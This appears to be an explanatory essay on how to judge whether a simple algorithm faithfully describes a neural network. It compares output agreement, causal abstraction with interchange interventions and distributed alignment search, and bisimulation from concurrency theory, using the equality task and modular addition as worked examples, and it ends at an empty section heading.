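# Branching bisimulation and input-output agreement as tests of whether an abstraction is faithful to a neural network

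## What it means for a simpler algorithm to describe a network

A neural network performs a long series of simple steps. It multiplies numbers by stored weights, adds the results, applies a fixed function, and passes the new numbers on. A training procedure finds the weights, so a network can perform a task well without anyone knowing how it does so. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of machine-learning research that tries to work out how trained networks do what they do. It typically produces an *interpretable abstraction*, a short algorithm that people can follow and that is meant to describe what the network computes.

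*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) points out that in one sense researchers already know every low-level causal fact about a network, because its weights and activation functions account for everything it does. But those facts don't help anyone understand it. A transparent algorithm might help, provided it is a faithful interpretation of the network and not a plausible story unconnected to its internals.

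The meaning of "faithful" is not settled. The weakest reading is *input-output agreement*, which means that the network and the algorithm give the same output for every input considered. In the stronger sense, a *faithful abstraction* also represents how the network reaches those outputs. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call these behavioural and explanatory faithfulness. They define an explanation as explanatorily faithful to the extent that the intermediate activations it gives at each layer closely match the network's own. But if an algorithm's intermediate values are True and False, they can't be compared with a vector of sixteen real numbers until someone supplies a translation, and the choice of translation matters a great deal. The glossary of *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural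 Networks* (2026) formally defines "circuit", "intervention", "alignment" and every other term it lists except "mechanistic explanation", which it marks "N/A".

Computer scientists faced a similar problem much earlier in concurrency theory, the study of systems whose parts run at the same time and interact. They needed to know when a simple specification and a complicated implementation count as the same process, and they developed several criteria, some stricter than others. To apply any of these criteria to a neural network, we must first describe the network and its abstraction as systems that move from state to state.

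### A forward pass as a sequence of states

One run of a network from input to output is a *forward pass*. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, write it as a chain of functions, one per layer. For a network with three hidden layers the chain is:

```
h1 = f0(x)     h2 = f1(h1)     h3 = f2(h2)     p = f3(h3)
```

Here x is the input, and h1, h2 and h3 are the *hidden states*, the vectors of activations at each layer. The last function turns h3 into a probability for each possible answer, and the most probable answer counts as the network's output. The same x always produces the same three hidden states and the same output.

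### An abstraction as a smaller machine

*Research agenda* (Jenner, 2023) proposes a general format for computations that covers both the network and the simpler algorithm. A computation has a set of memory states, a function that performs one step, a test for whether it has finished, and ways to encode inputs as states and decode states into outputs. A forward pass fits this format if the memory state consists of the current hidden state and the layer number. The layer number is needed because each layer applies its own function.

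An abstraction is a second machine with its own states, usually fewer than the network has. An *abstraction map* α takes each state of the network to a state of the abstraction. Many papers call this map τ, but this report uses α because τ has a different meaning in concurrency theory. The map is part of the claim that the abstraction describes the network. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026), which presents a procedure for evaluating explanations of networks, therefore evaluates a candidate algorithm together with the maps that tie it to the network.

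Not every α gives a sensible abstraction. The usual requirement is a *commuting diagram*, where taking a step in the network and then applying α gives the same result as applying α and then taking a step in the abstraction. If f is the network's step and g is the abstraction's, the requirement is that α(f(h)) = g(α(h)) for every state h.

Take a layer that turns a pair of numbers (a, b) into (2b, 2a). Let α add the two numbers up, and let the abstraction's step double whatever it has:

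```
(3, 1)  ---- layer ---->  (2, 6)
   |                         |
   α                         α
   |                         |
   v                         v
   4    ---- double --->     8
```

Both routes from the top left to the bottom right arrive at 8. They agree for every other starting pair too, because 2b + 2a is twice a + b. So someone who cares only about the sum can forget the individual numbers and still follow the computation exactly.

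Now suppose that α keeps the first number and drops the second. It maps both (3, 1) and (3, 5) to 3. The layer sends these pairs to (2, 6) and (10, 6), which α maps to 2 and 10. To make the diagram commute, g would have to send 3 to both 2 and 10, so no such g exists. In general, a suitable g exists exactly when any two states that α maps to the same value are still mapped to the same value after a step.

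The commuting diagram is a weak consistency condition. Jenner notes that it holds trivially if the abstraction keeps everything, and also if it has one state and keeps nothing. The "black box" abstraction, as Jenner calls it, is a more awkward case. In it, α maps each state to the output that the computation will eventually reach from there, and g leaves that output unchanged. The diagram commutes because taking another step never changes the final output, yet the abstraction contains no information about how the network gets there. Jenner proposes also requiring that an abstraction be as small as possible and help predict the aspects of the output that one cares about. Both requirements seem to favour the black box if anything, and Jenner allows that abstractions which reflect the structure of the computation may need further criteria.

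A second limitation of the format, which Jenner also lists, is that each step of the network must correspond to exactly one step of the abstraction. A network with a dozen layers may well carry out a two-step algorithm, in which case most of the layers have no step of their own to match. Concurrency theory has a standard device for this situation.

### The network drawn with arrows

*A Short Introduction to Process Theory* (Middelburg, 2016) defines a *labelled transition system* as consisting of a set of states, a set of actions, a set of arrows and an initial state. Each arrow leads from one state to another and is labelled with an action. For example, a counter that can hold the values 0 to 3 has four states, and its arrows are labelled "inc" (one up) and "dec" (one down).

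A *trace* is a sequence of actions that a system can perform from its initial state. Two systems are *trace equivalent* if they have the same set of traces. Middelburg regards trace equivalence as all that matters for the counter. Any system counts as such a counter, however it works inside, if its traces are exactly the sequences in which the number of "inc" actions so far minus the number of "dec" actions is always between 0 and 3.

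We can treat unmatched steps as *silent steps*, written τ, which are changes of state that an observer cannot see. To compare the traces of systems with silent steps, we first delete every τ. Two systems are then trace equivalent if they have the same sequences of visible actions.

With that, a network with three hidden layers looks like this:

```
start --in(x)--> h1 --τ--> h2 --τ--> h3 --out(y)--> end
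```

Each possible input x has one such row. All the rows begin at the same start state, the only state with more than one arrow leaving it. The arrow in(x) represents the first function in the chain, and out(y) represents the last function and the selection of the most probable answer. An observer of this system sees the input and the answer.

A candidate algorithm has a drawing of the same kind, with its own states between the input and output arrows and perhaps a different number of silent steps. The two drawings are trace equivalent exactly when they give the same output y for every input x, so trace equivalence and input-output agreement are the same test for systems drawn this way. This depends on treating the layers as silent. Showing the content of each hidden state as a label on the arrows would make trace equivalence a far stricter test, which hardly any simpler algorithm could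 pass.

### Three algorithms for one task

In *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) trained a small network on the *hierarchical equality task*, which developmental and cognitive psychologists use to test relational reasoning. The input is four objects, x1 to x4. The output is True if x1 = x2 and x3 = x4 are both true or both false, and False otherwise. For example, (A, A, B, B) gives True because both pairs match, (A, B, C, D) gives True because neither pair matches, and (A, B, C, C) gives False because only the second pair matches.

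Sutter and colleagues reused the task with a network small enough to examine closely. Its input is four objects, each a list of four numbers between −0.5 and 0.5, for sixteen numbers in all. Each of its three hidden layers has sixteen neurons. After training on about a million examples, the network answers more than 99% of new cases correctly.

Both groups consider the same three candidate algorithms:

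- **Both equalities.** Work out whether x1 = x2 and whether x3 = x4, then compare the two truth values. Cognitive scientists widely assume this one.
- **Left equality.** Work out only whether x1 = x2. The final step looks at x3 and x4 directly and gives the answer.
- **First argument.** Copy x1, and leave all the actual work to the final step.

To treat these algorithms as state machines, we have to include in each state any inputs that the final step still needs. The table shows each algorithm's state after its first step on three inputs.

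| Input | Both equalities | Left equality | First argument | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (A, A, B, C) | True, False | True, B, C | A, A, B, C | False |
| (B, B, B, C) | True, False | True, B, C | B, B, B, C | False |
| (C, C, A, B) | True, False | True, A, B | C, C, A, B | False |

The first algorithm is in the same state on all three inputs, the second is in one state on two of them and another state on the other, and the third is in a different state on each. With three possible objects, there are 81 possible inputs. After one step, the algorithm that computes both equalities can be in 4 different states, the one that computes the left equality in 18, and the one that copies x1 in 81. The algorithms do quite different things in the middle of a run, but their outputs, in the last column, are the same. Geiger, Wu and colleagues say that the two alternatives also solve the task perfectly.

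Some networks have a clearly correct description. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues constructed one by hand. Four of the eight neurons in its first hidden layer encode whether the first pair matches, and the other four encode whether the second pair does. The relevant part of α maps each group of four neurons to True or False. The algorithm that computes both equalities describes this network because they designed the network to implement it. They report that when training sets the weights instead, looking at those weights gives no insight into whether the network implements that algorithm.

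### What else should count?

All three algorithms are trace equivalent to one another and to any network that solves the task without error. If a description only has to match the network's outputs, there is no fact about which of the three the network uses, and the choice among them is a matter of convenience. What else, if anything, should an abstraction have to match?

There are four main answers to what makes a simpler algorithm a faithful description of a network. The first requires only that the algorithm give the network's output on every input under consideration. The second, *causal abstraction*, also requires that interventions on the algorithm's variables and on the matching parts of the network have matching effects. Researchers check this with *interchange interventions*, which replace part of a run's internal state with the value it takes on another input. The third, *branching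 bisimulation*, comes from concurrency theory and requires that the two systems also have the same options available at corresponding moments, including at the states they pass through during silent steps. The looser *weak bisimulation* puts no condition on those intermediate states. The fourth answer is that no single equivalence is right, and that the choice depends on what someone wants to use the abstraction for.

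## The case for comparing outputs only

The simplest of the four answers is that a description is good enough if it gives the same outputs as the network. People use networks for their outputs, and a wrong diagnosis does the same harm whichever internal steps led to it. The output test is also easy to run because the final answers of the network and the algorithm are already in the same format. Comparing hidden states with the algorithm's variables requires choosing an abstraction map first.

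Gabriel Goh, then an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, gave a working definition along these lines in a 2019 online discussion about turning networks into human-readable code. Goh thought floating-point rounding made exact agreement nearly impossible, and proposed "effectively identical IO" instead. An interpretable network should be able to replace the original without affecting final accuracy. This allows rounding weights and deleting those that don't affect accuracy, but Goh was not interested in looser approximations.

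Read literally, this condition is weaker than input-output agreement. Two classifiers that are each right 90% of the time can disagree on as many as 20% of inputs if they err on different ones. A replacement with the same accuracy could therefore mispredict when the original fails, which is often what people want to know.

In *Research agenda*, Jenner asks why anyone should want to mirror a network's internals at all. Suppose someone gives you a simple Python program and guarantees that its input-output behaviour closely approximates the network's, but the program uses an entirely different algorithm, even at a high level of abstraction. Jenner thinks the program would still be massively useful, and this seems right. You could study it to find inputs that lead to bad outputs, and because of the guarantee, your findings would apply to the network too.

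A description of outputs alone also can't be wrong about the network's internals, since it makes no claim about them. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, call a model with no internal structure trivially faithful, and note that more structure brings more chances of error. They warn that such a trivially faithful model has no content. They also note that infinitely many algorithms solve any task, because one can always add useless steps. Someone who only wants to predict outputs can accept both points and pick whichever algorithm is easiest to read.

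### Scores for circuits

Current research still relies heavily on outputs. A common kind of explanation is a *circuit*, a small part of the network that is supposed to be responsible for some behaviour. To test one, researchers *ablate* everything else, which means replacing the other activations with uninformative values, and then measure how much of the behaviour survives. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, use this formula:

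```
faithfulness(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))
```

Here m(M) is the intact network's average score on the task, m(C) is its score with only the circuit C intact, and m(∅) is its score with everything ablated. One of their tasks is to continue "The parents" with "are" rather than "is", and m measures how strongly the network prefers the right verb. If the preference were 4 in the intact network, 0 with everything ablated and 3.8 with only the circuit intact, the circuit's faithfulness would be 0.95. In the language model Llama 3.1 8B, Arora and colleagues reached nearly perfect faithfulness with about 200 neurons.

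This score does involve the internals, because it shows that certain parts are enough to produce the behaviour. But it measures only the output, so it can't check an account of what those 200 neurons compute. A high score also doesn't show that the network depends on the circuit. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) reports that 15 of 16 prompts reached a faithfulness of 0.95, and that a median of 12 neurons was enough to reach it. For some prompts, though, removing the small circuit left much of the target word's probability intact, because other pathways supported the same word. Arora and colleagues therefore also calculate *completeness*, which measures how much of the behaviour survives when only the circuit is ablated.

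*MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, measures faithfulness at many circuit sizes and derives two scores from the resulting curve. One measures how well circuits perform the task, and the other measures how closely their performance matches the full network's, whether good or bad. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) suggests that the matching score may be more useful when the aim is to explain the full algorithm. Even so, a perfect matching score means only that the circuit and the network favor the correct answer to the same degree.

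Faithfulness scores may not even rank circuits well by their outputs. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared pairs of equally large circuits. They scored each circuit's faithfulness on one set of prompts, by how closely its output probabilities matched the intact network's, and then counted how often it gave the network's answer on new prompts. Among circuits that four automated methods had found in language models, the circuit with the better faithfulness score agreed with the network less often in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the method. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that some of these reversals could arise because the score compares probabilities while the count compares top answers. But ablation also makes the circuit run on unusual inputs, and restoring selected signals from the intact network corrected the ranking in 96 of 100 persistent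 reversals.

### Scores for replacement models

Another approach replaces parts of the network with more readable components. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues replace the network's multi-layer perceptrons, the blocks that process each position in the text separately, with *transcoders*. Each transcoder is trained to reproduce a block's output from its input using a few active features at a time. They call the resulting network a *replacement model*. Researchers then trace how the features affect one another and treat what they find as an account of the original network.

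Whether this is justified depends on how well the replacement matches the original, and the usual check is whether both predict the same next word. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, reports agreement on only about 50% of prompts when transcoder reconstructions completely replace the computations they approximate. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports 98.7% agreement for a much smaller model. To study a single prompt, researchers add correction terms that make the match exact, but the resulting agreement is not evidence that the transcoders are right. The standard can be looser for image generators. In *DifFRACT* (2026), the transcoders count as faithful enough for circuit analysis because the replacement produces qualitatively the same images.

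A high percentage of matching outputs can be weaker evidence of faithfulness than it seems. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) adds sparse components to a base model so that it imitates a version trained for reasoning. The imitation agrees with its target on 86.4% to 90.8% of next-word predictions, depending on how many features are active. But the base model alone already agrees with the target on about 61%, because many words are easy to predict. The paper also compares hidden states and reports the result separately as "internal faithfulness".

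*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) objects to the output criterion because it counts two mechanisms as equally faithful if they always give the same output in tests, even if the readable parts of one correspond to nothing in the original. This seemed to happen on a much-studied task.

### Two ways to add on a circle

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small networks on modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock, where three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock. The networks added two numbers a and b on a clock with 59 hours. There are only 59 × 59 = 3,481 possible inputs, so one can check them all.

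Earlier research had found that such networks place the numbers around a circle and add the two angles, as in the clock example. Zhong and colleagues call this the *Clock* algorithm. They argue that some networks use a different one, *Pizza*, which takes the midpoint between the two numbers' positions on the circle. On a clock face, the midpoint between 10 and 3 lies on the line through the centre that passes halfway between 12 and 1. The midpoint between 12 and 1, which also add up to 1 o'clock, lies on the same line. Each sum has its own line, so the network only has to work out which line the midpoint is on.

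The method works less well when the two numbers are far apart on the clock. The midpoint of 12 and 1 is close to the rim and easy to place, but the midpoint of 10 and 3 is only about a quarter of the way from the centre to the rim. The midpoint of opposite numbers, such as 1 and 7, is the centre, which lies on every line. No two numbers are exactly opposite on a 59-hour clock, but some come close, so the networks use several circles with the numbers in a different order on each.

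For a single circle, the two algorithms give each candidate answer c the following score, or *logit*:

```
Clock:   cos(w(a + b − c))
Pizza:   |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))
```

The constant w sets the spacing of the numbers on the circle. Both scores are highest when c is the correct sum. The extra factor in the Pizza formula doesn't depend on c and is never zero with 59 hours, so in exact arithmetic the two formulas pick the same answer for all 3,481 inputs.

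The Pizza and Clock algorithms can be told apart by their logits. The correct answer's logit depends on the distance between a and b in Pizza but not in Clock. Zhong and colleagues measured how much of the variation in this logit the distance explains, on a scale from 0 (all of it) to 1 (none of it). They compared two networks that differed in their attention, the mechanism by which a transformer combines information from different positions. The network with fixed, uniform attention scored 0.17, and the one with ordinary trainable attention scored 0.85. When they reduced the first network to a single circle, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in its logits and the Clock formula about 75%.

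Even the output test requires a decision about what counts as output. If only the answer counts, a Clock description fits both networks perfectly. It would still mislead someone about the network with uniform attention, whose accuracy on one circle falls to zero at certain distances between a and b. The other network's accuracy shows no such pattern. The main objection to comparing only answers is that a description can get every answer right and still wrongly predict what happens when somebody alters the network. Causal abstraction tests descriptions on such predictions.

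### One algorithm or two?

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) later disputed how different the two networks are. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* argues that both networks share a more abstract algorithm, an approximate version of the Chinese Remainder Theorem. The theorem lets one identify a number from its remainders. For instance, the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves remainder 3 on division by 7 and remainder 10 on division by 13 is 10. In the networks, each group of neurons works with one circle and narrows the answer down to a set of numbers that are neighbours on that circle. The sets from several circles have only the correct answer in common.

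McCracken and colleagues regard Clock and Pizza as two implementations of one algorithm, just as a programmer can implement breadth-first search, a standard way of exploring a graph, with a queue or a linked list. They support this view with another comparison of outputs. When they replaced neurons in networks of one to four layers with the simple wave functions their theory predicts, accuracy held up across a wide range of training settings.

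Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, go further and deny that there are two implementations. They found that the first-layer activations of a Clock network and a Pizza network trained by Zhong and colleagues form the same disc of midpoints. They also found almost no difference between the two designs across hundreds of newly trained networks. They proved that the Clock representation can't arise in the first layer if the neurons have a certain simple form and treat the two inputs alike, and they conclude that it doesn't occur naturally. But the 0.17 and 0.85 still need explaining, so part of the dispute may be about how large a difference must be to count as a second algorithm.

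The question remains open. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) cites Clock and Pizza as evidence that a task can have several solutions, and also mentions the proposed unification. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues, 2026) still checks which of the two its networks use. Changing the training rule also made the same algorithm occupy the equivalent of about 154 or about 254 of a layer's 256 neurons. The spread-out version was more robust to losing neurons, while the concentrated one later learned subtraction about twice as fast. Test accuracy was 97.6% for the spread-out version and 99.8% for the concentrated one.

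Whether two of these networks perform the same computation depends on the level of detail, since they may share their answers and the remainder algorithm but differ in their logits or their use of neurons. This partly supports comparing outputs only, because a strict test can distinguish networks by details nobody needs. But saying that a network uses the remainder algorithm is a claim about its internals. A lookup table with 3,481 rows gives the same answers without the algorithm, and a network whose layers all count as silent steps is even branching bisimilar to such a table.

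### All inputs and tested inputs

Researchers can test every input for modular addition, but this is unusual. A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 word fragments has about 10^47 possible inputs that are ten fragments long. Every score for a language model therefore comes from a small sample of inputs, and no sample provides the guarantee in Jenner's thought experiment.

Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, describes how a transcoder can match a network's outputs on a sample while using a different mechanism. The network takes the absolute value of each number in a list, handling every position separately. Olah trained a transcoder to imitate it on random lists, except that 5% of the data consisted of one repeated list, with 1 in the first three positions and 0 elsewhere. The transcoder developed a feature that recognised this list and produced its whole output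 at once, which let it use fewer active features, whereas the original network treats that list like any other. Olah presents the result as preliminary, and worries that a transcoder with a different mechanism may behave differently on unfamiliar inputs.

Agreement on every possible input would remove that worry. The mechanisms could still differ, as the three algorithms for the equality task do, which is why Georg Lange, who studies replacement models, considers faithfulness a stronger claim than agreement on unfamiliar inputs. Someone who cares only about outputs can reply that a difference in mechanism doesn't matter if it never affects the outputs. But they still have the practical problem of establishing that two systems agree on inputs nobody has tried.

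Jenner answers that the most tractable way to robustly approximate a complicated computation's outputs may be to approximate its internal structure. On this view, the outputs are still what matters, and matching the internals is a means of getting them right. Jenner calls this a hypothesis and offers little support for it except that it is intuitively plausible and seems true in some examples. It applies at best when the approximation has to hold across many inputs. For a narrow range, one could train a smaller model from scratch, though there would be no guarantee that it generalises as the original does.

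Jenner also conjectures that any short proof that two circuits agree on every input works by showing that they have a similar structure. Nobody has yet stated this conjecture precisely enough to prove or refute it, and Jenner wouldn't be surprised if any reasonable formal version turned out to be false.

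## The case for testing under intervention

A network can agree with a description on every tested input because two features always occur together in those inputs. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) gives an example using only images of handwritten digits in which the ink is red exactly when the digit is large. Networks trained on up to 60,000 of these images made no errors on new images of the same kind. But the networks had learned to rely on the colour of the ink, so under interventions that changed a single variable, their outputs disagreed half of the time with those of a model that uses the digit's shape.

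Comparing outputs can cover changes to the image, such as a large green digit, if the test includes those images as inputs. It doesn't cover changes inside the network, such as overwriting an internal unit's value. Causal abstraction tests a description on both kinds of change.

### What causal abstraction requires

Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues treat both the network and the algorithm as *causal models*. A causal model is a set of variables, each with a rule that calculates its value from other variables. In the algorithm that computes both equalities, the variables are the four objects, the two truth values y1 and y2, and the answer. In the network, every neuron is a variable. An *intervention* replaces a variable's rule with a fixed value and recalculates everything that depends on it. If y1 is set to False, the algorithm computes its answer as if the first pair didn't match, whatever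 the objects are.

Much of the theory comes from *Abstracting Causal Models* (Beckers and Halpern, 2018), which defines when one causal model is an abstraction of another. In their account, the abstraction map determines which interventions correspond. An intervention on the detailed model matches one on the simple model if the map takes the states that the first leaves possible to exactly the states that the second leaves possible. In the earlier example, where the map adds a pair of numbers (a, b), fixing the pair at (3, 1) matches fixing the sum at 4. Fixing only a doesn't match any setting of the sum, because b can still make the sum anything.

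The abstraction holds if corresponding interventions have corresponding results:

```
change to network   ---- matches ---->   change to algorithm
       |                                         |
      run                                       run
       |                                         |
       v                                         v
values of neurons   ------- α ------->   values of variables
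```

This commuting diagram is like the one for a single step, but here α translates a whole finished run, with the values of the neurons in every layer, and the diagram has to commute for every permitted intervention. Beckers and Halpern call an abstraction *strong* if it permits every intervention on the simple model. They point out that this requirement is sometimes too strict, because the simple model's variables may not be logically independent. For example, if an algorithm keeps both the sum and the average of two numbers, no state of any network corresponds to a sum of 4 and an average of 7.

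A map could satisfy all this and still mix every neuron into every variable, which would reveal little about where the network represents each one. *Constructive abstraction* rules this out by dividing the neurons into non-overlapping groups, one for each variable of the algorithm plus a group of leftovers, and requiring α to compute each variable from its own group alone. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues show that any such map amounts to dropping the leftover neurons, merging each group into one variable, and then merging values of each variable. In their hand-built network for the equality task, the leftovers are the neurons in the later hidden layers.

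They motivate merging values with an example from the philosopher Stephen Yablo. If a bird has learned to peck at anything red, it is misleading to say the bird pecks at a target because the target is crimson, since it would also peck at a scarlet one.

### One interchange, step by step

Nobody can try every possible value of every neuron, so researchers usually insert only values that arise in real runs. An interchange intervention, or swap, uses two inputs, a *base* and a *source*. The researcher runs the network on the source and records the values of some neurons, then runs it on the base while holding those neurons at the recorded values. The same swap in the algorithm gives the predicted output.

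Let the base be (A, A, B, C) and the source (A, B, C, C):

| Run of the algorithm | Left pair equal (y1) | Right pair equal (y2) | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | True | False | False |
| Source | False | True | False |
| Base, with y1 from the source | False | False | True |

The base and source runs both give False, but the mixed run gives True because neither pair now counts as matching. So if a group of neurons encodes whether the left pair matches, copying those neurons' values from the source run into the base run should change the network's answer to True.

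The first-argument algorithm gives a different prediction for the same two inputs. Its only intermediate variable is a copy of x1, which is A in both, so the output stays False when that value is copied from one run to the other. The two algorithms give the same output on every ordinary input, but their outputs can differ when an intermediate value is swapped.

The left-equality algorithm is harder to separate from the one that computes both equalities. Both predict True for this swap. The left-equality algorithm has no variable for the right equality, so it makes no prediction about swapping that value. A network that stores both equalities fits either algorithm.

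A network can even fit all three. Suppose its first layer only copies the four objects. The neurons for x1 and x2 together determine whether the left pair matches, so swapping them has the same effect on the answer as swapping y1. Passing the test for y1 therefore doesn't show that the network has already made the comparison.

Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues used code to check every case for their hand-built network, and found that the diagram commutes in all of them. The 81 inputs give 6,561 combinations of a base with one source, and 531,441 combinations of a base with two sources, one source for each truth value.

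### A description that fits every input and fails a swap

The same paper describes a tiny network that outputs the larger of two positive numbers, x1 and x2. One hidden neuron holds x1 − x2 and another holds x2 − x1, with negative values replaced by 0. A third holds x1 + x2. The output is half the sum of the three. For (5, 2), the neurons hold 3, 0 and 7, and the output is 5.

Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues simplify this network to "work out which number is larger, then copy it". This description gives the right output for every input, but it can fail when we intervene on the neurons. When the source input is (1, 9), the neurons hold 0, 8 and 10. If we copy the first two, which show whether the first or second number is larger, into a run on the base input (5, 2), the neurons hold 0, 8 and 7, and the network outputs 7.5. The description predicts 2, because the second number is larger in the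 source and the base's second number is 2. So although they present the description as a constructive abstraction, it holds only if we rule out interventions like this one. The description "add the gap between the numbers to their sum, then halve the result" correctly predicts 7.5.

How much this failure matters is debatable. Two positive numbers can't differ by 8 and add up to 7, so no input ever puts the network in this state. Someone who only wants to know what the network does in normal use therefore has little reason to prefer the second description, but someone who plans to edit its activations, for example to steer its behaviour, does. The swap on the equality task is less open to this objection, because the algorithm also reaches the mixed state (False, False) on ordinary inputs such as (A, B, B, C).

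### Variables spread over several neurons

Constructive abstraction assumes that each variable has neurons of its own, but in trained networks one neuron often helps to represent several things. Geiger, Wu and colleagues illustrate the problem with a network that computes "p and q", where 1 stands for True and 0 for False. It answers True if its two hidden neurons add up to more than 1.8:

```
h1 = 0.94p − 0.34q
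h2 = 0.34p + 0.94q
```

The candidate algorithm stores p and q separately and then combines them. With (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source, copying p from the source should change the output to True. If we assume h1 stands for p and copy h1, the neurons add up to only 1.54 and the network still outputs False.

But the two neurons together hold p and q exactly, rotated by 20 degrees. Rotating the hidden state back gives two coordinates equal to p and q. If we copy the first coordinate from the source and then rotate forward, the neurons sum to 1.88 and the network outputs True. The algorithm was a good description of the network, and the first test failed because we tested single neurons.

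The rotation is an *alignment map* φ, an invertible re-description of the hidden state. An algorithm is a *distributed abstraction* of a network if it is a constructive abstraction of the network re-described by φ. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) derives the corresponding swaps from a general theory of abstraction and proves that the combined map still gives a strong abstraction.

Nobody knows the right φ for a trained network in advance. *Distributed alignment search* (DAS), which Geiger, Wu and colleagues introduced, learns one:

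1. Freeze the trained network. Choose an algorithm, a layer, and how many coordinates to give each of the algorithm's variables.
2. Pick a base, a source and a variable. Carry out the swap in the algorithm and record its answer.
3. Run the network on both inputs as far as the chosen layer. Rotate the two hidden states, copy the variable's coordinates from the source to the base, rotate back, and finish the run.
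4. Adjust the rotation slightly so that the network's answer moves towards the algorithm's. Repeat with many other examples.

The score for the resulting alignment is the *interchange intervention accuracy* (IIA):

```
IIA = average over b and s of [ N(b, v from s) = A(b, v from s) ]
```

Here b is the base, s is the source, and v is the variable to swap. N is the network's answer after the swap and A is the algorithm's. The bracket is 1 if the two answers are equal and 0 otherwise. If the source always equals the base, the swaps change nothing and IIA reduces to input-output agreement.

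φ needs some restriction, because Sutter and colleagues proved that, under fairly weak assumptions, an unrestricted φ can make any algorithm fit any network that solves the task. DAS restricts φ to rotations and similar linear maps.

### What the search found

Geiger, Wu and colleagues applied DAS to networks trained on the equality task, where guessing gives an IIA of about 0.5. In the first layer of a network with 16 neurons per layer, the best alignments scored 1.00 for both equalities, 0.90 for the left equality and 0.52 for the first argument. A brute-force search through groups of neurons, without rotations, reached only 0.60 for both equalities.

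The low score for the first argument is informative, but the gap between 1.00 and 0.90 probably isn't. An alignment that works for both equalities should contain one that works for the left equality, and the search may have missed it. In a network with 32 neurons per layer, both algorithms scored 0.99.

The first layer might still only store the objects and leave the comparison for later. To check, they looked for the first object's identity in the coordinates for the left equality. The score was 0.51, so as far as rotations can show, the network represents the equality and not just the objects.

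A second experiment turned out differently. It tested BERT, a language model, on judging whether one sentence implies another that differs by a single word. For instance, "A man is talking to someone in a taxi" implies the same sentence with "car" in place of "taxi". DAS found coordinates for whether one word implies the other, with an IIA of 1.00. But these coordinates split almost perfectly into one part for each word, with a score of 0.98, so they recorded the two words rather than the result of comparing them.

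Researchers still use the method on much larger models. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) applies it to a Llama language model and concludes that the model uses ordinary base-10 addition to reason about cyclic concepts. In *Bucketing the Good Apples*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) use swaps to separate the inputs on which a description works well from those on which it doesn't.

### Why its supporters think networks suit the test

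Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues argue that neural networks are unusually good subjects for causal experiments. Scientists who study brains, economies or the weather can't precisely measure and manipulate all the small parts. In a neural network, a researcher can read every activation, set any of them to an exact value, and run the same input again with nothing else changed. They therefore think researchers can and should test claims about a network's structure very strictly.

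Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues contrast this with LIME, a popular method that explains a network's answer by fitting a simpler model to its outputs on similar inputs. LIME needs no access to the internals and gives the same explanation for any two networks with identical behaviour. Its inventors count that as an advantage, but Geiger and colleagues argue that such methods therefore reveal nothing meaningful about the causal structure between input and output.

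Precise access makes the test feasible, but it doesn't show that everyone needs an explanation that passes it. Someone who will never alter a network may have no use for predictions about altered networks. Causal abstraction partly allows for this, because an algorithm with no intermediate variables only has to match the network's outputs.

### What the usual score leaves unchecked

The definition of causal abstraction compares every variable of the algorithm with the corresponding part of the network after each intervention, while IIA compares only the final answers. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) describes IIA as "oblivious to" the algorithm's "variables, its mechanisms, or its causal graph".

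An abstraction can therefore get a perfect score without matching the network. For example, an algorithm for the equality task might compute y1 and y2, count the matching pairs, and answer True if the count is 0 or 2. A network might also compute y1 and y2 but then store only one bit, whether they agree, and output that as its answer. If we align the count with this bit, swapping in the values from a source input with a count of 0 or 2 makes both the algorithm and the network answer True. With a source count of 1, both answer False. Swaps of y1 and y2 also give matching answers, so IIA is 100%.

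Yet the network has no count. The bit is the same for no matching pairs and for two, so no α can recover the count from it, and the full definition would reject this algorithm. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues construct α for intermediate variables by pairing the neurons' values on each input with the algorithm's values on the same input. They note that the abstraction fails if two inputs give the same neuron values but different algorithm values, as happens here with an input that has no matching pairs and one that has two.

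DAS doesn't carry out this check. Sutter and colleagues observe that it mostly ignores how the abstraction map is constructed and relies on the translation of outputs, which is known in advance. *PLOT* (2026) presents another method for locating variables and states that its alignments specify where and how to intervene, but not how to translate a neuron's value into a variable's value.

Even the full definition places little constraint on the order and timing of steps, because it concerns which variables depend on which. In the algorithm for both equalities, neither truth value depends on the other, so a network could compute them in the same layer or in different layers, in either order, and fit equally well.

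Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues take this much further with bubble sort, which repeatedly passes through a list and swaps neighbours that are in the wrong order. They first drop the individual comparisons, then merge the successive values at each position into one variable, and finally keep only the value on which each position settles. Every stage is a legitimate abstraction, and the last maps an unsorted list directly to a sorted one. Any other correct sorting procedure has the same input-output description. Causal abstraction can preserve a great deal about how a computation unfolds, but only if someone chooses an algorithm that includes those details.

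### Interventions in place of steps

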